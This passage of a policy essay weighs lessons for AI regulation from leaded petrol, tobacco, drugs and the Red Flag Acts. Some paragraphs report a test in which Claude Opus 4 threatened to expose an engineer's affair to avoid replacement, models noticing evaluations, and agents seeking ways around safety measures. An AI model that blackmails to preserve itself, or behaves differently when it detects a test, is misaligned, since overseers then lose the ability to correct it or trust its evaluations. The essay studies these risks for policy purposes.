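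This is nearly the reverse of capture, because the government was using its power to change a company's policy, but it could still weaken safety. Other developers have seen what happened to a supplier that set conditions, and may decide not to set any. A government that depends on a few companies for military software also has a reason to spare them from costly rules. If it spared them without being asked, that would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, but the public would be no safer. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

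Secrecy makes regulatory capture difficult to detect. In early November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing new models. Without knowing the rules or the reasons for each decision, outsiders can't tell whether officials treated a company leniently or, if they did, whether the reason was its lobbying, its usefulness as a supplier or the safety of its model.

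### Weaker rules or fewer rivals

Some critics think the leading AI companies want strict rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues more generally that laws written for a new technology tend to protect the firms already selling it, because those firms help write them.

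The worry that regulation favors large companies is reasonable. A requirement that costs $10 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but half at one that earns $20 million. The economist Sam Peltzman, who tried to measure the cost of the 1962 drug law, has pointed out that large drug companies and banks bear the cost of regulation more easily than small ones (Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022)).

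Philip Morris, which sold about half of American cigarettes, supported the 2009 law that gave the FDA authority over tobacco. Its main competitors opposed the law, and critics called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act because they expected its limits on advertising and new products to protect the leading brand. But a rule can benefit a company and still be worth having, and many public health groups supported this one too.

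So far there is more evidence that AI companies want weaker rules than that they want rules to hold back competitors. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviews touched on the second motive, and one expert doubted that regulation could add much to the barrier when training a model already costs a billion dollars. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) is wary of a central AI regulator but notes that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to keep others out. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company trying to shut out start-ups would probably not choose a law that mostly exempts them, although such a law might help it against a large rival with weaker safety practices.

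Both charges may be true of different companies, or of one company at different times. Some kinds of evidence would help to separate them.

| Evidence | If a company wants weaker rules | If it wants to shut out rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions it seeks | For itself, such as a higher threshold | None for small developers |
| Private requests | To soften rules that it praises in public | To require costly steps that it already takes and that add little safety |
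| Response to a cheaper rule that is just as safe | Support, or opposition to any rule | Opposition |
| Effects after the law passes | Little change in companies' behaviour | Fewer new developers, with no gain in safety |

The private requests are probably the most useful of these, but American companies only have to disclose roughly how much they spent on lobbying and which bills they discussed, not what they asked for. Wei and colleagues cite reports that many companies which support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Publishing the amendments that companies send to legislators would let anyone compare them with the companies' public positions.

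### What might prevent capture

Publicly funded expertise addresses the most basic problem, which is that officials have to ask companies how the technology works. The sums are modest. Araujo and colleagues put the set-up funding for the EU's AI Office at €46.5 million, less than the AI super PACs spent on a single round of congressional elections. Taxpayers could also replace the fees that companies pay for reviews of prescription drugs, at a cost of about $1.4 billion a year, or $4 per American. But Congress can cut a budget more easily than it can let a fee lapse, so an agency funded by taxpayers instead of companies may become more dependent on politicians. Expertise can also bring bias. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, a former congressional staffer, thought that technical advisers made offices less likely to support the strictest forms of regulation. Industry has funded some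 of those advisers.

Cooling-off periods can stop officials from moving straight to the companies they regulate. Senior American officials generally may not lobby their old agency for a year, but they can join a company at once and advise it behind the scenes. A one-year ban on taking the job would barely have delayed Wright's move to Purdue. A longer ban would do more, but it would also deter good applicants, a serious problem when AI companies pay several times what a government can. A narrower rule could bar reviewers for two or three years from joining only those companies whose products they had handled, with some compensation in return.

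When power is divided between agencies, a company has to win over more than one of them. Moss and Carpenter trace this idea to research in the 1990s. But rival agencies can duplicate each other's work or leave gaps that each expects the other to fill. The American states already provide a check on federal capture to some extent, since they sued tobacco companies and Meta when federal agencies could not or did not act. Federal pre-emption of state laws therefore removes a protection against capture as well as the laws themselves. Congress could limit the damage by letting states enforce whatever national law replaces their own.

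Publishing the reasons for a decision takes an agency little effort and makes the other evidence of capture easier to collect. The FDA publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves, so outsiders can compare Wright's doubts about OxyContin with the label. The government can't publish a classified test of a model's hacking ability, but it could state why it cleared or delayed the model and give the secret details to a court or a congressional committee. Moss and Carpenter also want the White House office that reviews new regulations to examine cases where an agency failed to act. This would help against corrosive capture, which often leaves no decision to challenge.

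The most ambitious proposal is to license private regulators. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) summarises a version by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in which the government sets the results it wants and private firms compete to supply the oversight. In Ball's version, developers would choose whether to join. Those that met a private body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over what customers do with their models, and the government could authorise several bodies and supervise them. Private firms can pay higher salaries than governments and change their methods faster.

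But a developer that chooses its own regulator will be tempted to choose a lenient one. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to reduce this problem. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported that plants met pollution limits when they did not. For some factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues arranged for auditors to be assigned at random, paid from a common fund and checked by a second team. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limits, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Governments could assign and pay AI auditors in the same way. They would need to be more cautious about Ball's protection from lawsuits, because it would remove some of the cases in which victims could force a developer to hand over its documents.

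## Where the comparison with AI fails

People still write about leaded petrol, cigarettes and PFAS in large part because scientists eventually confirmed their dangers. An AI company could fairly reply that past warnings that proved right are little evidence of whether a new one is right. It could also point to ways its product differs from petrol and pills. Several of these objections are strong, but they weaken some methods of governing AI much more than others.

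### Alarms that proved false

Suppose scientists warn about 100 new products and are right about 20. Historians then write books about those 20. Readers of the books might conclude that governments should act on every early warning, although that would have meant restricting 80 harmless products.

Acting on all 100 warnings could still be the better policy, because one kind of mistake can do much more damage than the other. Let *p* be the chance that a warning is right, *H* the harm that a restriction would then prevent, and *C* the loss from restricting a harmless product. On average, restricting prevents more loss than it causes when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). If 20 of the 100 warnings are correct, this holds for acting on all of them when *H* is more than four times *C*.

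Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, tried to count the false alarms among 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation or unfounded scares. A case qualified if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions.

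| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, radon in houses |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones, breast implants |
| No government acted on the alarm | 11 | Bendectin, the MMR vaccine |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, a maize disease |

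*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) criticised an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), for calling many highly uncertain risks real. Cox objected, for example, that it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and disputed statistical links as proven causes. The 2013 list gives some support to this criticism, since it classes the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the FDA considers it safe.

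The share of false alarms depends even more on the unsettled cases. Of the 64 cases that Hansen and Tickner called real, false or unsettled, 6% would be false alarms if every unsettled risk turned out to be real, and 56% if every one turned out to be harmless. The 88 cases are also not a random sample of warnings or regulations. Hansen and Tickner's count can't establish their conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with missed hazards. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

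The four false alarms had very different consequences. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 American products that contained it had to carry a warning. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism did not apply to people, and Congress dropped the warning in 2000. Saccharin stayed on sale throughout.

The swine flu campaign did more damage. In January 1976 a new strain, similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, infected 12 soldiers in New Jersey, one of whom died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Officials suspended the campaign after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because a rare nerve disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others. The expected epidemic never came. The government spent more than $100 million on the campaign and paid another $83 million in compensation.

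One of the government's vaccine advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Officials thought distribution would then take too long, as it had in the 1957 pandemic. Their worry was reasonable, but stockpiling would have done far less harm if the alarm proved false.

### Bendectin and breast implants

Lawsuits can also drive a safe product off the market. At the peak of its use, up to a quarter of pregnant American women took Bendectin, a morning sickness drug. Its maker had earlier tried to bring thalidomide to the United States, so people had some reason for suspicion. *FDA Approval of Doxylamine–Pyridoxine Therapy for Use in Pregnancy* (Slaughter, Hearns-Stokes and colleagues, 2014) reports that letters in medical journals began to link the drug to birth defects in the late 1960s, and that more than 300 lawsuits were pending by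 1983.

In 1980 an FDA committee reviewed 13 studies of Bendectin and birth defects. Eleven found no link and two suggested a weak one, and the committee unanimously concluded that the data as a whole showed no association. The company still withdrew the drug in 1983, because insurance was costing it $10 million a year and sales brought in only $13 million. FDA's *Determination That Bendectin Was Not Withdrawn From Sale* (1999) confirmed that the reason was neither safety nor effectiveness. *Maternal safety of the delayed-release doxylamine and pyridoxine combination* notes that the agency approved an identical combination under a new name in April 2013.

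Birth defects in the United States did not become less common after the drug was withdrawn. Hospital admissions for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy rose from 7 per 1,000 live births in 1974–80 to 15 or 16 in 1981–87, although some of that rise may have come before the withdrawal.

These figures rule out harm on the scale of thalidomide, but not a small increase in risk. About 3% of babies have a major birth defect. If a quarter of pregnant women took a drug that raised their risk by a tenth, from 3% to 3.3%, the national rate would rise only to 3.075%, which nobody would notice. *Vitamin B6 in nausea and vomiting of pregnancy* cites a large study in Quebec that linked the same combination to birth defects, though most of the evidence still favours the drug.

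In a 1993 Bendectin case, the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges must check whether an expert's methods are scientifically reliable before a jury hears the expert's evidence. Suits that blame chatbots for suicides need the same check, because chatbots have hundreds of millions of users and some of them will die by suicide whatever a chatbot tells them.

Silicone breast implants, which bankrupted Dow Corning, are a more complicated case. The FDA took most of them off the market in 1992 because their makers had not shown they were safe, and allowed them back in 2006. In 2011 the FDA warned of a possible link to a rare cancer of the immune system, and in 2019 one maker recalled its rough-surfaced implants because of that risk. The original fear that implants caused immune system diseases was mostly wrong, but it was right to demand better studies.

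Better evidence would have helped companies that were wrongly accused of selling unsafe products, as well as the public when the accusations were true. Hindsight is therefore a much stronger objection to using the historical cases to justify bans than to using them to justify tests and disclosure.

### The Red Flag Acts

Opponents of early AI regulation often cite Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865. It limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required each to have a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag.

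Parliament was thinking of steam engines that weighed up to 14 tons and frightened horses. The railways and the horse-drawn carriage trade feared the competition and also pressed for strict limits. But the law made no exception for lighter vehicles, so it also covered the small petrol cars that appeared in the 1880s. Parliament made the flag optional in 1878 but required someone to walk in front until 1896, when it also raised the speed limit to 14 miles an hour.

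The law probably slowed Britain's motor industry, and critics say it lost the country its early lead. But petrol cars had existed for only about ten years when Parliament repealed the restrictions, and by 1913 Britain was making more cars than Germany. Parliament was also right that motor vehicles were dangerous, since road accidents in Britain killed more than 7,000 people in 1930. But it wrote a rule for one kind of vehicle and took 31 years to correct it.

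AI laws that use computing power as a threshold could age just as badly, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments be able to replace computing power as the measure, as well as adjust the threshold. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the updates take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

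### Choosing cases before knowing how they ended

Anderson-Samways and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly picked historical cases for AI by intuition. They instead scored American federal agencies on features that an AI regulator would probably need. Of the 16 agencies that scored highest, six regulate banks or financial markets. Researchers relying on intuition had neglected some of these, and the five industries compared here do not include finance either. Yet bank supervisors have long experience with sudden failures that spread from one firm to another.

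Some of the measures are crude. The study measured how well agencies deal with uncertainty by counting words related to uncertainty in their regulations. The FDA ranked last, although its drug reviewers spend much of their time judging uncertain trial results. The researchers also tried to measure attention to unlikely disasters, probably the most important feature for frontier AI, but dropped the measure because the results were not valid.

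Scoring agencies also leaves out technologies that had no regulator, and it does not correct for hindsight. Researchers could correct for hindsight by listing every product covered by a warning in a leading medical journal between, say, 1950 and 1990. They would sort the products by what people knew at the time, such as whether a private firm held most of the evidence and how quickly any harm would appear. They would draw cases at random from each group and only then look up what happened. The study could estimate how often warnings were right, how often companies already knew of the danger, and what was lost by acting early when the warning was wrong.

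### Executives who warn the public

Tobacco executives denied that their product was dangerous, whereas AI executives often say theirs is. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In November 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS's *60 Minutes* that AI companies could end up like cigarette or opioid companies, which knew of dangers and did not talk about them.

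One difference is that some AI companies publicly warn of disaster. A company that does so invites regulation and cannot easily claim later that nobody could have foreseen the harm. But a general warning gives people little to act on. A hospital manager who hears that there is a 25% chance of AI going very badly still doesn't know which system to disconnect. A useful disclosure identifies the model, what it did, how often and under what conditions.

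AI companies have published some findings of this kind. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a test in which its Claude Opus 4 model worked for a fictional company and read emails showing that an engineer who planned to replace it was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. A month later Anthropic published similar tests of 16 models and found harmful behaviour in models from every developer it included. Other researchers could repeat these tests and look for a remedy.

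Companies have been slower to disclose specific facts about their own failures. OpenAI's leaders had spoken for years about the danger of losing control of AI, yet the company's first statement on the Hugging Face break-in left out the early warning signs.

A general warning can protect a company that withholds specific facts. After warning labels became mandatory in 1966, cigarette makers could tell juries that smokers had read them. Facebook warned investors in its 2016 annual report that other companies might misuse its users' data, although it already knew that Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue, holding that a company can mislead investors by presenting something that has already happened as a mere possibility. The same test would suit AI companies, which often describe loss of control as a future risk.

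Frequent warnings may also lose their effect. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce propaganda. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, but sceptics have cited it ever since.

### Harm that arrives all at once

Lead and tobacco injured people slowly enough for scientists to study the victims and for governments to act while most of the eventual harm was still avoidable. Some of the harms feared from AI, such as an engineered pandemic or a system that escapes human control, could be sudden and irreversible, so a country can't wait for one to happen before learning how to prevent them.

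A clean record offers little reassurance about events of this kind. People have used chatbots widely for about four years without a catastrophe. Assuming the chance of one was the same each year, that record rules out only a yearly chance above 53%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It is even weaker evidence about next year's models, which will be more capable.

The best reply is that governments can use other evidence. Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, forecasts and tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave as evidence, though they note that the science of testing AI is still immature. Reports of near misses also help, as early reports to NASA about pilots' mistakes did. But acting before anyone has been hurt makes false alarms more likely. In 1976, several widely held theories about the timing of flu epidemics wrongly led the government to expect a disaster.

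The formula for acting on warnings doesn't solve this problem. If a disaster would do a thousand times as much harm as a needless restriction, the formula justifies the restriction whenever the chance of disaster is above 0.1%. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely, so a government could use the formula to justify almost any restriction. A better first step is to prepare measures that do little harm if the danger isn't real, such as a rehearsed procedure for shutting down a company's agents. Like a stored vaccine, these measures help only if people can use them faster than the harm spreads.

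The comparison with earlier products works better for slower harms from AI, such as a chatbot that worsens some users' delusions. Governments could study these much as they studied lead, but companies may have replaced the models by the time the results appear.

### A product that changes, acts and spreads

Ethyl's additive had one main purpose, and refiners could replace it without giving up petrol. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and its dangerous skills are often valuable too. A model that finds software flaws helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. Regulators therefore can't simply remove the dangerous skills. They can restrict who uses them and for what, as governments do with prescription drugs, but that requires companies to know who their customers are.

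Models also change faster than agencies can write rules. A fixed list of tests, like the one in the EU's chemicals law, would soon miss new abilities. Rules about the quality of a company's testing last longer, but they leave the company more discretion, and some developers will use it badly.

AI agents can do things that neither the developer nor the customer asked for. Chemical leaks and drug side effects are also unintended, but an AI agent can look for ways around safety measures. People who train and supervise humans or animals have more experience with that problem than product regulators do.

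A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so passing a test it could detect is weaker evidence of safety than a successful drug trial. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked that it might be being tested in about 13% of the conversations in one set of automated tests.

From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Governments could similarly require AI companies to monitor their models in real use. But Volkswagen's engineers had written the software deliberately, so investigators could look for documents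 and witnesses, whereas an AI developer might train a model to recognise tests without intending to or knowing that it had.

Finally, a model is a set of files. The FDA recovered most of Massengill's elixir, but nobody can recover every copy of a model that people have downloaded or stolen. If a model stays on the developer's computers, however, the company can withdraw it from all users within minutes, which was not possible with any earlier product.

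### Rival states

The United States could protect its children from leaded petrol whatever other countries did, because most of the exhaust stayed near the road. Restraint by one country achieves less with frontier AI, because a dangerous model from abroad can still reach its citizens and a foreign rival may gain military or economic power in the meantime.

Hatz describes a model of competition between states in which spending on safety can increase risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Closely matched rivals are particularly dangerous in this model. Diplomacy may not remove the pressure to race either. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, seeing it as a way to preserve the American lead.

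Countries have sometimes restrained an industry together. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The agreement restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund later helped poorer members pay for alternatives. But scientists had already found a hole in the ozone layer, and manufacturers were developing substitutes. Neither condition holds for AI, where experts still dispute the main dangers and a more capable model has no substitute.

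Rivalry is therefore a good argument against long delays, but not against most other kinds of oversight. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of their foreign rivals. A 30-day government test before release would use up about an eighth of that lead, and a ten-month review like the FDA's would use up all of it. Protecting whistleblowers or reporting an escaped agent would use up almost none. When companies cite competition with China to oppose a rule, officials should ask how long that rule would delay them.

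### Which mechanisms carry over

Hatz argues that comparing two technologies can be useful even when they differ, because finding out that an old policy would not work for AI is also a lesson. The grades below are judgments of how much each difference weakens a mechanism.

| Mechanism | How well it carries over | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Well | Employees see unreleased models and can speak before anyone is hurt; it causes almost no delay |
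| Duty to disclose specific findings | Well | It helps to settle both true and false alarms, though some details must stay confidential because attackers could use them |
| Court discovery | Well for past harm | Companies keep detailed records, but a suit usually has to wait for an injury |
| Third-party evaluators | Partly | They can look for hazards before release, but they depend on access and a model may recognise the test |
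| Adverse event reports | Partly | They can reveal escapes and near misses, but they miss diffuse harm and come too late for a sudden catastrophe |
| Negligence and strict liability | Partly | They suit ordinary injuries, but no company could pay for a catastrophe |
| Pre-market approval | Partly | It would make companies produce evidence, but nobody has an agreed test, and harm can begin during internal use |
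| Recall | Well for models on the company's computers, badly for the rest | A company can switch off its own service but cannot retrieve copies |
| Fixed lists of tests | Badly | New abilities appear faster than agencies can revise the list |
| Waiting for proof of injury | Badly | The first injury could be irreversible, and by the time slower harms are proven the model may be obsolete |
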